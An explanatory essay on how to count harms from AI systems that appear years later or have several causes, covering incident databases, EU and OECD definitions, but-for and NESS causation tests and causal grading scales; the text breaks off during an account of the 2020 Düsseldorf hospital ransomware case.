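# Counting AI harms that arrive years late and have several causes

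## Why late and shared harms are hard to count

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system helped to cause harm or near harm, though most laws and databases use narrower, differing definitions. In 2018, Sean McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database, a public collection of these events, because aviation and nuclear power had learned from their recorded failures and the makers of AI had no such record. Regulators, researchers and companies now keep lists as well. Counting is fairly easy when a robotaxi hits a cyclist, because the injury is immediate and the car is still at the scene. It is much harder when the harm surfaces years later, or when people, organisations or an illness also helped to cause it.

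### A missed tumour

In an invented case, a woman has a chest scan at a hospital in March 2023. An AI tool that checks scans for tumours marks hers as clear. The radiologist, who has far too many scans to read that day, glances at the scan and agrees, but it shows a small tumour. Another doctor finds the cancer in January 2025, after it has spread, and the woman dies in March 2026. The cancer might have killed her even if the radiologist had found it in 2023.

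Whether the tool caused her death depends on what counts as a cause. A harm has a but-for cause if, without that cause, it would not have happened or would have taken a different form. The tool was a but-for cause of her death only if the radiologist would have spotted the tumour had the tool not marked the scan clear, and earlier treatment would have saved her or at least given her more time.

Experiments on how doctors respond to AI readings give mixed evidence about the radiologist's part. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong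 ones, so they don't show how the same doctors would have done with no suggestion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers overturned a mistaken first reading more often when it came from an AI than when it came from a human, and the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high. So one cannot assume that the tool swayed the radiologist.

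A contributing cause is one of several factors that helped produce a harm, whether or not it was the main one. The tool, the hospital's staffing and the cancer itself could all be contributing causes of this one death. This is a looser standard than a but-for cause, and people counting harms need it because some harms are overdetermined, meaning that two or more causes were each enough to produce the harm, so removing one changes nothing. Suppose the radiologist was so tired that he would have missed the tumour without the tool, and that the tool's all-clear would have misled him even if he had been rested and unhurried. The diagnosis would still have come late if only one of these causes had been removed. A mechanical but-for test would therefore count neither as a cause, which can hardly be right.

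Nobody can rerun the three years to find out, but someone counting harms can give a recorded case a causal grade, a label for how strongly the evidence supports the AI system's causal role. A grade of "possible" might be fair before anyone reopens the woman's file, and "probable" once a specialist has compared the old scan with the tool's log.

Analysts can estimate harm more reliably for a group of patients than for a single patient. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with the same kind of tumour and the same missed scan, 70 die within three years, where 40 would have died with prompt treatment. The other 30 are excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the event. An analyst can estimate their number without knowing which people they were. The attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a particular cause. For the late diagnosis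 it is 30 out of 70, or about 43%. The family still cannot learn from these figures whether the woman was one of the 30 or one of the 40.

A death with several causes can be counted fully or fractionally. Full counting assigns the whole death to every cause that contributed to it, so the same death could appear in a table of deaths involving AI and in a table of deaths involving understaffing. Both tables can be correct, but anyone who adds them together counts that death twice. Fractional counting avoids this by dividing the death among its causes, perhaps half to the AI tool and half to understaffing, but someone has to choose the shares.

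### Three delays

Suppose the woman's death enters a public database in November 2026. The latency, which is the time between the AI system's action and the harm, is three years if one counts from the scan to the death. For the next six months, the family and the hospital knew that she had died but not that the tool had played any part, until a review in September 2026 found the old scan. It took another two months for a journalist to write about the review and an editor to make the entry. These eight months are the reporting delay, the time between the harm and its appearance in a record.

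The three steps are worth keeping apart because they depend on different things. Latency depends largely on how fast the tumour grows, and no reporting law will shorten it. Recognition depends on whether anyone has a reason to look back and whether the hospital has kept the scan and the log. The final step depends mostly on press coverage, lawsuits and editors' time.

Harm from a missed cancer can realistically take three years to appear. Radiology Business' *Family sues radiologist, alleging 'negligence' contributed to loved one's untimely death* describes a case from Cyprus with no reported AI involvement. A radiologist called an MRI scan "unremarkable" in November 2021. The patient died of pancreatic cancer in September 2024, and the family is now suing.

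Even immediate harms are recorded late. A car crash injures people at once, yet Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents they took from the AI Incident Database. The database's own chart of reporting lag measures the time from the incident to the first published report (AI Incident Database, *Apps and Summaries*), so it leaves out the further wait until an editor creates the entry. The full delay can last years. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 entries added to the database between May and July 2026. One is about a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, and another is about an AI-enabled navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023.

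Counters can't wait indefinitely, so they often set a counting window, the period after an event within which a harm still counts as its result. The woman's death does not count as an AI harm if the window is one year from the scan, but it may if the window is five years.

### Known victims and statistical ones

Once the hospital's review connects the scan to the woman's death, hers is an identified death, meaning the death of a known person that an investigation has linked to a cause. Without the review, her death would have shown up only as a slightly higher death rate among the hospital's cancer patients, and only if someone had calculated that rate.

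Some harms may never be traced to a specific victim. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses effects that spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. It cites the allegation that YouTube's recommendation algorithm showed election-fraud content disproportionately to the users who most doubted the election's legitimacy. It is unclear whether any single viewer was directly harmed, and the paper describes the danger as one to society.

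The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is hard to count even though its victims could be listed. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm can be said to have ended, and an editor could defend recording either one entry for the whole affair or one for each family.

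### Who counts, and what for

People count AI harms for at least five reasons, and the missed tumour looks different under each.

Engineers and safety researchers want to learn from failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review of nine safety-critical industries, treats learning and accountability as the main benefits of incident reporting. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used records from the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which AI causes harm, and they warn that remedies aimed only at the model may neglect failures of human oversight. For the purpose of learning, the woman's scan counts as one complete failure in March 2023, of both the tool and the check on it, and would be worth recording even if she had lived.

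The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to sort every record in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity, with the caution that the patterns are only indicative because reporting is voluntary. Telling whether harms are getting better or worse also requires asking the same question each year. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for such questions that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. One could ask how many of the patients whose scans the tool read had a tumour missed each year, or how many of the patients who died of lung cancer had an earlier scan on which an AI tool had missed the tumour. The woman is correctly counted in 2023 under the first question and in 2026 under the second.

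Either way, the analyst needs to know the exposure, which is the number of uses or decisions that could have led to harm, or of people who could have been harmed. Dividing the number of harms by the exposure gives a rate. If the hospital runs twice as many scans through the tool, the tool will miss roughly twice as many tumours even though it has not become any worse.

Companies and hospitals may also count harms because the law requires it. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of high-risk systems are to report serious incidents to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues explain that California's law and, from 2027, New York's are far narrower, applying to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and only to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The maker of a hospital scan reader would almost certainly fall outside both American laws. Reporting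 duties also leave no way to count a death as partly caused by AI, because the death either meets the threshold for a report or doesn't.

Insurers and risk assessors care more about the next thousand patients than about this one. They can use the 43% directly, counting each death like hers as an expected 0.43 of a death due to late diagnosis, without settling which patients would have lived. But they also need to know the exposure. Abraham and colleagues stress that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely the systems are used and how often people report the harm.

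Finally, courts assign liability, and the AI system's part in a harm can make little difference to their verdicts. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one suit, much as in the case above, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest and the patient died after delayed treatment. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a digest of medical research, about two in three mock jurors sided against the radiologist whether the AI had also missed the cancer or there had been no AI, with a difference of less than two percentage points. Someone counting incidents might well record the AI's miss as a contributing cause, even though it made no detectable difference to these verdicts. The jurors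 were judging only the radiologist, though, and a suit against the tool's maker could end differently.

### What the growth figures count

The best-known figures come from groups that track trends in AI incidents. The AI Incident Database held 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor based on news articles, which listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards by October 2026.

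These figures count records, not injured people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the entries described individual people and three described safety tests, so readers can infer almost nothing about the number of victims from the total.

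A rise in recorded incidents does not prove that AI has become more dangerous. A raw count depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI and how much harm each use causes. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, attributes part of the growth to closer media scrutiny, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

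### Four errors

The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the collection as representative of "public incidents", because it relies on events that the popular or research press has covered. Mengesha and colleagues point out that news-based databases in general favour sudden, dramatic events over chronic ones. The press is less likely to report a slow death from cancer, for example. An empty category in these databases is therefore weak evidence that no harm has happened.

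Someone counting harms can also count the same one twice. A lawsuit over the woman's death may look like a new event to someone who doesn't know about the hospital's review. She may also be named in a list of identified deaths and included in an estimate of excess deaths at the same hospital. Adding the list to the estimate then counts her twice, and an editor can't find a duplicate entry because the estimate doesn't list individuals.

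Dating a harm wrongly can also lead analysts to attribute it to the wrong version of a tool. If an analyst files the death under November 2026, when the entry appeared, it will look like evidence about the tool the hospital uses now. But the version that missed the tumour ran in March 2023, and the maker may have replaced it several times since.

The last error is to assign the harm to the wrong cause. Someone counting harms may blame the tool for a death that the cancer would have caused on the same day anyway, or may blame the radiologist alone because his signature is on the report and nobody kept the tool's log. Paeth and colleagues concede that the but-for question sometimes cannot be answered, but they do not think this is a reason to stop recording.

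Avoiding one of these errors often makes another more likely. Extending the window from one year to five would include the woman, but it would also include patients whose tumours no treatment could have stopped.

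## Deciding whether the AI system counts as a cause

The length of the window matters only if the AI tool had some part in the woman's death. The AI Incident Database, the OECD and EU law each word this condition differently, so they can give different answers about the same scan.

### The wordings in use

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. If so, they exclude the event. The system "need not be the sole or dominant cause", and calling it implicated does not mean that it was defective or that its maker broke the law. The guide also excludes events in which AI was present but did not help cause the harm, such as a leak of employee data from a company's AI project through a fault in ordinary access controls.

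The OECD's definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. It does not require proof that the harm would not have happened without the system, and it sets no level of probability. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act uses the same phrase to define a serious incident, but applies it to "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" and leaves out use. If a fraudster uses a voice-cloning program that works as intended, the resulting harm easily fits the OECD definition. Whether it counts under the Act is doubtful, because the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance.

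The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* reads "leads to" as a but-for test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. A parenthetical then relaxes this to cases where the harm was "reasonably likely", or more likely than not, to have been avoided. Those are two different standards, and the draft doesn't specify which applies. Indirect effects also count. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. In another, a recruitment system discards good candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer sees only the people who passed. The draft excludes incidents that are due to "unexpected errors by the system-users".

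The missed tumour closely resembles the medical example, but the tool's maker would probably not have to report the death under this law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, makers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations under the Act. Deaths fall under the separate rules for medical devices.

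### Whether the EU test is in force

The Act required the European Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the but-for reading is still provisional.

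Lawyers also disagree about when the reporting duty begins. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain most of the duties for high-risk systems, the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The reporting duty, Article 73, is not in those sections, so Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, treats it as having applied since 2 August 2026 to most AI in regulated products. But Pinsent Masons, another law firm, lists incident reporting as part of the postponed regime.

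The amendment's wording supports the earlier date, but its practical effect looks closer to the later one. The rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that reached the market before Chapter III applies, unless their makers significantly change the design afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030. Nearly everything in use today falls into one of those groups. An absence of Article 73 reports in 2026 or 2027 would therefore be very weak evidence that no serious incidents had happened.

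### An error that a person approved

The radiologist looked at the woman's scan and agreed with the tool. His agreement does not remove the tool's part in the harm under any of the three wordings. It is harder to decide what to compare the actual events with, because "without the AI" can mean several things here.

If the hospital had had no tool, the overworked radiologist would have read the scan unaided. If he would have missed the tumour anyway, the tool was not a but-for cause of the late diagnosis. But if the tool had worked properly and flagged the tumour, he would presumably have looked again and found it, so on that comparison the tool's miss was a but-for cause. The hospital might also have bought the tool instead of paying for a second radiologist. In that case, two people would have read the scan if there had been no tool, and the answer depends on how good the second one was.

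Atherton and McGregor's guide permits more than one of these comparisons, since it lets an editor ask what would have happened without "the AI system, output, omission, or AI-enabled use". The Commission's draft removes only the incident or malfunction, which most naturally means comparing the outcome with that of a working tool. Neither choice is wrong, because a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know what would happen without it, while an engineer trying to improve it needs to know what a correct reading would have changed. But neither of them can get that information from a total that mixes the two comparisons.

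The guide makes this harder by defining an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. If the radiologist is part of the system, imagining the system away removes him too, and then nobody reads the scan. The broad definition also complicates near misses, which the guide counts only when something independent of the system prevented the harm. A built-in safeguard that worked usually doesn't qualify. Had the radiologist caught the tumour, one editor could call him an independent check and another could call him a built-in safeguard. Coding the tool's output and the human check separately is safer, because the tool's miss then stays visible whether or not the radiologist caught the tumour.

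The tool may also have cleared the scan without the radiologist relying on it. If he had finished his report before he opened the tool's reading, the all-clear did not affect the report. The guide usually treats a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on as an error or a hazard, and by the same logic this scan would not be an AI incident.

The tool's maker probably could not use the exclusion for unexpected user errors by arguing that a competent radiologist would have looked harder. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, so the maker can hardly call such an error unexpected. The exclusion fits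 better if a technician loads another patient's scan by mistake.

### A harm that came sooner

Asking whether the woman would have died anyway is useless, because everyone dies eventually. Suppose treatment in 2023 would have kept her alive until September 2027. The missed scan then shortened her life by eighteen months. The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" suits this case well, because her death in March 2026 is a different event from a death in September 2027.

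Taken literally, the phrase would make far too many things count as causes. A death at three o'clock differs in its concrete form from a death at four or a death in another ward, so an AI tool that merely assigned the woman her bed would become a cause of her death. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar complaint in 1986 about theories that define events so finely that almost everything nearby becomes a cause. The AI Incident Database's wording, "substantially the same way", avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the editor, though two editors may well disagree about a terminally ill patient who died three weeks early. Someone counting harms can set a minimum loss of time, or record the estimated loss and let each user of the data choose a cut-off.

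An editor who counts a death only if the patient would "probably" have survived the three years with prompt treatment will reject all 70 deaths in the hypothetical group of 100 patients, including the 30 that the delay caused. The chance that the delay made the difference to any one of the 70 is about 43%, which is below the 50% that "probably" implies.

The answer changes if the editor tests for late diagnosis instead of death. Missing the tumour delayed the diagnosis in all 100 cases, provided the radiologist would otherwise have found it. The editor could record 100 late diagnoses with confidence and estimate the number of deaths statistically. This seems better than deciding yes or no for each death, but it works only if the entry states which harm the editor tested.

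### A crime that AI made easier

Atherton and McGregor's guide counts intentional misuse, even when the tool worked as designed. But the AI must have made a difference to the harm, and it is not enough that the criminal found it convenient.

A hypothetical fraudster phones older people and pretends to be a grandchild in trouble. Without AI, he can make 50 calls, and one person in 50 pays. With cloned voices and automatic dialling, he makes 1,000 calls at the same success rate, so 20 people pay instead of one. If the 50 people he would have called without AI were a random selection from the 1,000, each victim had a 5% chance of being called anyway. The harm to any particular victim therefore probably would not have happened without AI, even though AI did not make the calls more persuasive.

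Now suppose that the fraudster uses a chatbot to tidy up one email to a company's accountant, who would have paid even if the email had been clumsy. The chatbot saved the fraudster ten minutes, but the company would have lost the same money on the same day without it, so the event fails the but-for test and should not be counted. Using AI to write a scam therefore counts as a cause only if it changed who lost money, how much they lost or when they lost it.

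Courts would often give the chatbot's maker a further defence, that the fraudster freely chose to commit the crime. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), the standard philosophical study of how lawyers reason about causes, found that lawyers and ordinary speakers commonly treat a deliberate, informed act as breaking the causal chain behind it. This is a poor rule for an incident database because it would remove almost every deepfake and AI-assisted scam, though it may be a fair way to assign blame.

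The EU wording covers fewer of these cases. The Commission's draft limits causation to a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It also covers only high-risk systems, while a different article of the Act covers incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. A scam could easily count as an AI incident for the OECD and the database without requiring a report under Article 73.

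### Two causes that were each enough

The but-for test works in all of these cases once whoever is counting has specified the harm and what to compare it with. It fails, however carefully it is applied, when the harm is overdetermined, meaning that two or more causes were each enough to produce it on their own.

In an invented benefits office, an application for housing support must pass two checks. An AI tool compares the applicant's income with tax records, and a clerk who cannot see the tool's result checks the applicant's documents. Either check can stop the application. One applicant is entitled to support, but the tool confuses her with someone who has the same name, and the clerk misreads the date on her lease. She gets no support and loses her flat.

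| AI tool | Clerk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects | Wrongly rejects | No support (what happened) |
| Wrongly rejects | Approves | No support |
| Approves | Wrongly rejects | No support |
| Approves | Approves | Support |

Either mistake alone, the tool's or the clerk's, was enough to stop the application, so correcting only one would not have helped. Under the but-for test, neither mistake therefore counts as a cause, although the applicant lost her home through these two mistakes and nothing else. If the office replaced the clerk with a second AI tool that made the same mistake, neither tool would count as a cause, and the harm would not be recorded as an AI harm even though the two AI systems produced it together.

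Courts faced this problem long before AI. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another and destroyed the plaintiff's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still held the railway liable, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other.

The NESS test is better. The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed and named it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on an idea in Hart and Honoré's book. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set." Under this test, the AI system's contribution was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together enough to produce the harm, and if the set would not have been enough without it.

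In the benefits office, three conditions were together enough to make the applicant lose her flat, whatever the clerk did: the tool's rejection, the rule that one rejection is final, and her inability to pay the rent herself. The last two would not have been enough without the tool's rejection, so the tool's mistake was a cause. The clerk's mistake was also a cause, because it was a necessary part of another sufficient set of conditions. The test does not measure how much each mistake contributed.

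The test also works when no single cause was enough. Suppose a fraud unit investigates any family with two warning signs, and one innocent family has three: a high AI risk score, an anonymous tip and a late form. The family would have been investigated without the score, and the score alone would not have triggered the investigation. The score still counts as a cause because it was enough when combined with the tip, and the tip alone was not.

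The requirement that the conditions were actually present rules out things that could have caused the harm but didn't. If the hospital's software sends the radiologist only the scans that the tool has flagged, nobody looks at the woman's scan after the tool marks it as clear. An editor applying the NESS test would then count the tool's miss as a cause, even if the radiologist was so exhausted that day that he would have missed the tumour anyway. His exhaustion is not a cause, because he never read the scan. Similarly, if the phone fraudster could have switched to a rival voice-cloning program, the editor would still count the program he used as a cause, and not the rival.

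One weakness of the NESS test is that its user must already know which conditions are sufficient for an outcome. The philosophers Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress argued in 2001 that this makes the test circular as an account of causation. That matters less to someone counting harms, who needs a consistent procedure rather than a definition of causation. A bigger practical problem is that some cancer patients survive a late diagnosis, so the delay is never strictly sufficient for death. The test therefore works better for identifying causes of the late diagnosis than causes of the death. Editors can also choose a set of conditions that gives the answer they want, which is a good reason to make them write the set down.

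The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute, keeps the but-for test as the general rule and makes an exception when several acts were each sufficient to cause the harm. Someone counting AI harms can likewise start with the but-for test, which is quicker, and use NESS only when the AI system fails that test because another cause was also present.

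### How far "indirectly" should reach

The obvious objection to "indirectly" is that it sets no limit on how remote a cause can be. Perhaps the radiologist was tired because an AI scheduling tool gave him a double shift, and perhaps a chatbot had recommended the hospital to the woman. Both would then have led indirectly to her death. The Commission's but-for test doesn't solve this problem. If the woman would have gone to a better hospital without the chatbot's advice, and its staff would have found the tumour in time, the chatbot counts as a cause. The but-for test can exclude a real cause in the benefits office and still admit a trivial one here, because it measures whether something was necessary and ignores how remote it was. The NESS test also ignores remoteness.

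The opposite complaint is that a strict test would discard most real harm. This is plausible if "strict" means that the AI must cause the harm directly. In all four of the Commission's examples of indirect causation, a person or organisation acts on the system's output. The same is true when a lawyer files a brief containing citations invented by a chatbot, one of the recurring cases in Atherton and McGregor's guide. A rule that excluded these events would still count harm from robots and self-driving cars but miss much of the harm from scoring systems, diagnostic tools and chatbots. "Most" is a guess, but a reader could easily take the skewed count as evidence that robots and cars are the dangerous systems.

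The second complaint seems more serious for a public database. If editors record how the AI system contributed, a user who dislikes indirect cases can filter them out later, but an event that an editor rejected may leave no trace. Regulators have more reason to be strict, because somebody must read and act on each report. The Commission interprets infringements of fundamental rights narrowly for this reason, to avoid a flow of reports that call for no action. Even so, the regulator's threshold for evidence is low. Article 73 requires a report once the maker has established a causal link or its "reasonable likelihood". If someone has died, the maker must report as soon as it suspects a causal link.

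A workable limit is to count the AI system as a cause only if what it did makes this kind of harm more likely in general. Double shifts make radiologists miss more tumours, so the scheduling tool can count as an indirect contributing cause. Recommending a hospital does not generally make tumours harder to find, so the chatbot's involvement is a coincidence, unless it was steering patients towards hospitals with bad records. People will still disagree about borderline cases, but they will be arguing about evidence rather than the meaning of "indirectly".

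### What to write down before coding

An editor who settles these matters case by case can reach either answer about the same scan, and may drift towards the answer that makes the better entry. The coding instructions should therefore fix the following choices before anyone opens a file:

- Which harm the editor tests. "Late diagnosis", "death" and "death within three years" can each give a different result for the same patient.
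- What replaces the AI system in the comparison: nothing, a correctly working version, or whatever the organisation would have used instead. An editor can record a second comparison too, but only one should decide whether the event enters the total.
- How much earlier or worse a harm must be before it counts as a different harm.
- How likely the causal link must be, and whether a case below that level disappears or stays in the record with a lower causal grade.
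- Which human acts, if any, end the AI system's responsibility for the count. The instructions need separate answers for careless approval, use that nobody could have foreseen, and deliberate crime.
- How remote a contribution may be, with two or three worked examples on each side of the line.
- When the editor may turn to the NESS test. Cases that pass only this test need their own label, so that anyone comparing the total with a stricter count can take them out.

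## Judging the cause of a single death

Once those choices are made, someone still has to read the woman's file and decide what caused her death. Doctors, coroners, prosecutors and drug regulators routinely make such judgments, but they require very different amounts of evidence. The closest real parallels to her death come from cyberattacks on hospitals in Düsseldorf, Alabama and London, which were not AI incidents. In each case, a computer system failed, care suffered, and people later argued about whether the patient would have died anyway.

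### Working through one file

An investigator should start with a timeline that gives a date and a source for every event: when the tool cleared the scan, when the radiologist opened the tool's reading, when he signed his report, when another doctor found the cancer, when the woman died and when anyone first suspected the tool. Sometimes the order of events is enough to show that the tool's reading could not have influenced the report, for example if the radiologist signed the report before he opened the reading, according to the log.

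A timeline also reveals cases in which nobody knows whether the AI was running. For *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public incident databases for deaths and found well over 30 fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles, most of them Teslas. In many of these accidents, it is unclear whether Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on.

The investigator then writes out the mechanism as steps that someone could check separately. The tool marks the scan clear, the radiologist relies on it, nobody looks again for 22 months, the cancer spreads, and a treatment that would have worked in 2023 no longer does. The full sequence is less certain than any single step. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the radiologist would have found the tumour if the tool had flagged it. The hypothetical group of 100 patients gives a 43% chance that the delay made the difference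 between dying within three years and surviving. If the two are independent, the chance that the tool's miss made that difference is 0.8 × 0.43, or about 34%. The record therefore needs separate grades for the tool's part in the late diagnosis, which can be probable, and its part in the death, which is only possible.

The next step is to list everything else that might explain the death. Some items are rival causes that would have led to the death without the tool, such as a cancer that was already incurable in March 2023. Others, such as understaffing, could have contributed alongside the tool's error. People with something to lose often present a second cause as if it ruled out the first, so it helps to ask whether each item, if true, would rule out the tool as a cause.

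A specialist, preferably one who doesn't know the outcome, should judge whether the woman would otherwise have survived. According to NHS England's *Patient safety incident investigation* (2022), guidance for hospital investigators, nobody who knows the outcome of an incident can look back on it without bias. An easy remedy is to mix the woman's scan with a few dozen others from the same month and ask several radiologists to read them all. If most of them miss the tumour too, a more careful human reading would probably not have saved her. The specialist should also estimate how much longer she would have lived.

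Finally, the record should state who reached the judgement, what evidence they saw, whether they had an interest in the answer and what standard of proof they used. A criminal court convicts only if it is sure, or very nearly so. A civil court usually asks whether a cause was more likely than not. In England, a coroner, who investigates unexplained deaths, asks whether it is more likely than not that something made more than a minimal contribution to the death, which is close to asking whether it was a contributing cause. Evidence that makes a link 70% likely would satisfy the coroner and the civil court but not the criminal court. So when a prosecutor drops a case for lack of proof, the suspected cause may still have contributed to the death.

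### A scale from drug safety

People who monitor medicines face the same problem, because in almost every report they receive, the patient was ill and had taken several drugs before something went wrong. By 2008, researchers had published at least 34 methods for judging whether a drug caused the harm, and experts had not agreed on the best one. The WHO-UMC scale, named after the World Health Organization and its drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, is among the most widely used. An assessor reads the whole case and chooses one of six categories. The right-hand column below shows one way to adapt them to AI.

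| Grade | Suspected drug reaction | Death after an AI error |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no illness or other drug explains the reaction, it eased when the patient stopped the drug, and it is a specific, recognised effect. If necessary, it came back with a new dose | Records prove every step from the AI's output to the death, and nothing else can account for the death at that time |
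| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and the reaction eased when the patient stopped the drug | A qualified reviewer with the file finds it more likely than not that the error contributed, whatever else did too |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but an illness or another drug could also explain the reaction | The steps are plausible, but a rival could explain the death, or no independent reviewer has reported on the file |
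| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible | The evidence favours a rival explanation |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data or is still examining them | An inquiry or a court case may supply the missing evidence |
| Unassessable | The information is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can repair it | The logs or medical records are lost, or conflict beyond repair |

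Drug assessors can ask what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug, and sometimes what happened when the patient took it again, but neither question helps with a death. An engineer can run a similar test on the tool by putting the stored scan through the version the hospital used in March 2023. If that version clears the scan again, the engineer has confirmed the error, but not its effect on the radiologist or the cancer. Assessors will therefore rarely grade the cause of a late harm as "certain".

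The rule for other causes also needs to change. The Naranjo score, a ten-question alternative published in 1981, adds two points if nothing else could have caused the reaction on its own and subtracts one if something could. A total of five to eight means "probable" and one to four means "possible", so this one answer can lower a case by a grade. That makes sense when the choice is between a drug and a disease. But most people who die after a medical error already had an illness that could have killed them, and copying the rule would downgrade nearly all of them. So the adapted "probable" depends on whether the error contributed, and a second contributor does not lower the grade.

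Anyone who publishes grades should also publish their definitions, because scales can define the same grade differently. On the WHO-UMC scale, a reaction is *possible* only if its timing is reasonable. On another scale, which appears in *Pharmacovigilance of antimalarial treatment in Africa*, a possible reaction "may or may not follow a reasonable temporal sequence". A reaction that came at an odd time could be graded possible on the second scale and unlikely on the WHO-UMC scale.

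A grade such as "probable" describes how strong the evidence is that an AI system contributed to a death, not how much it contributed. A small contribution may be easy to prove and a large one very hard.

### What a death certificate leaves out

Death certificates offer a different way to handle several causes. In Part I of the standard international form, the doctor writes the immediate cause of death at the top and the chain of conditions that led to it on the lines below. The chain ends at the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the sequence, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that caused a fatal injury. In Part II, the doctor lists contributing causes, which are other significant conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of the chain.

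The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Jennine Romeo*, a coroner's report on an English patient whose inquest ended in March 2026, gives a real chain of causes. Line Ia is multi-organ failure, line Ib is the loosening of an artificial heart valve, and line Ic is the leaking natural valve that surgeons had replaced. The coroner concluded that she died of complications from the surgery and from a second operation. Most mortality tables use only the underlying cause, so they would probably list her death under heart-valve disease and leave out the operations.

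The doctor of the woman with the missed tumour would probably record lung cancer as the underlying cause of death. The death certificate might not mention the late diagnosis at all, because a late diagnosis is neither a disease nor an injury. Someone who searched death certificates for AI errors would therefore find almost none, however many there were.

The definition of the underlying cause also excludes some AI failures, because it depends on where the fatal sequence began and not on how much each cause mattered. When a robotaxi kills a cyclist, the crash is the underlying cause because it started the sequence. A diagnostic tool that misses a tumour only fails to stop a sequence already under way, so it can never be the underlying cause, even if a correct reading would have added thirty years to the patient's life.

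An incident database can usefully copy the form's layout, with one field for the chain of events and another for other contributors. But it should not follow the practice of publishing only the cause at the bottom of the chain.

### Düsseldorf, 2020

On 10 September 2020, staff at Düsseldorf University Hospital discovered ransomware, software that locks files so that criminals can demand payment. The attackers had apparently meant to extort the affiliated university, and they handed over the decryption key once police told them they had hit a hospital. By then the hospital had stopped admitting emergency patients. On 11 September an ambulance crew had to take a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, to Wuppertal instead. *Cyberangriffe auf Kliniken* (Teichmann, 2025) puts the delay to her treatment at about an hour. She died shortly afterwards.

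Within a week, the state justice ministry suggested that the delay had led to her death, as DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020) reported, and prosecutors opened an investigation into negligent homicide. They later extended it to whether the hospital was partly at fault. The *New York Times* called the case the first known death from a cyberattack.

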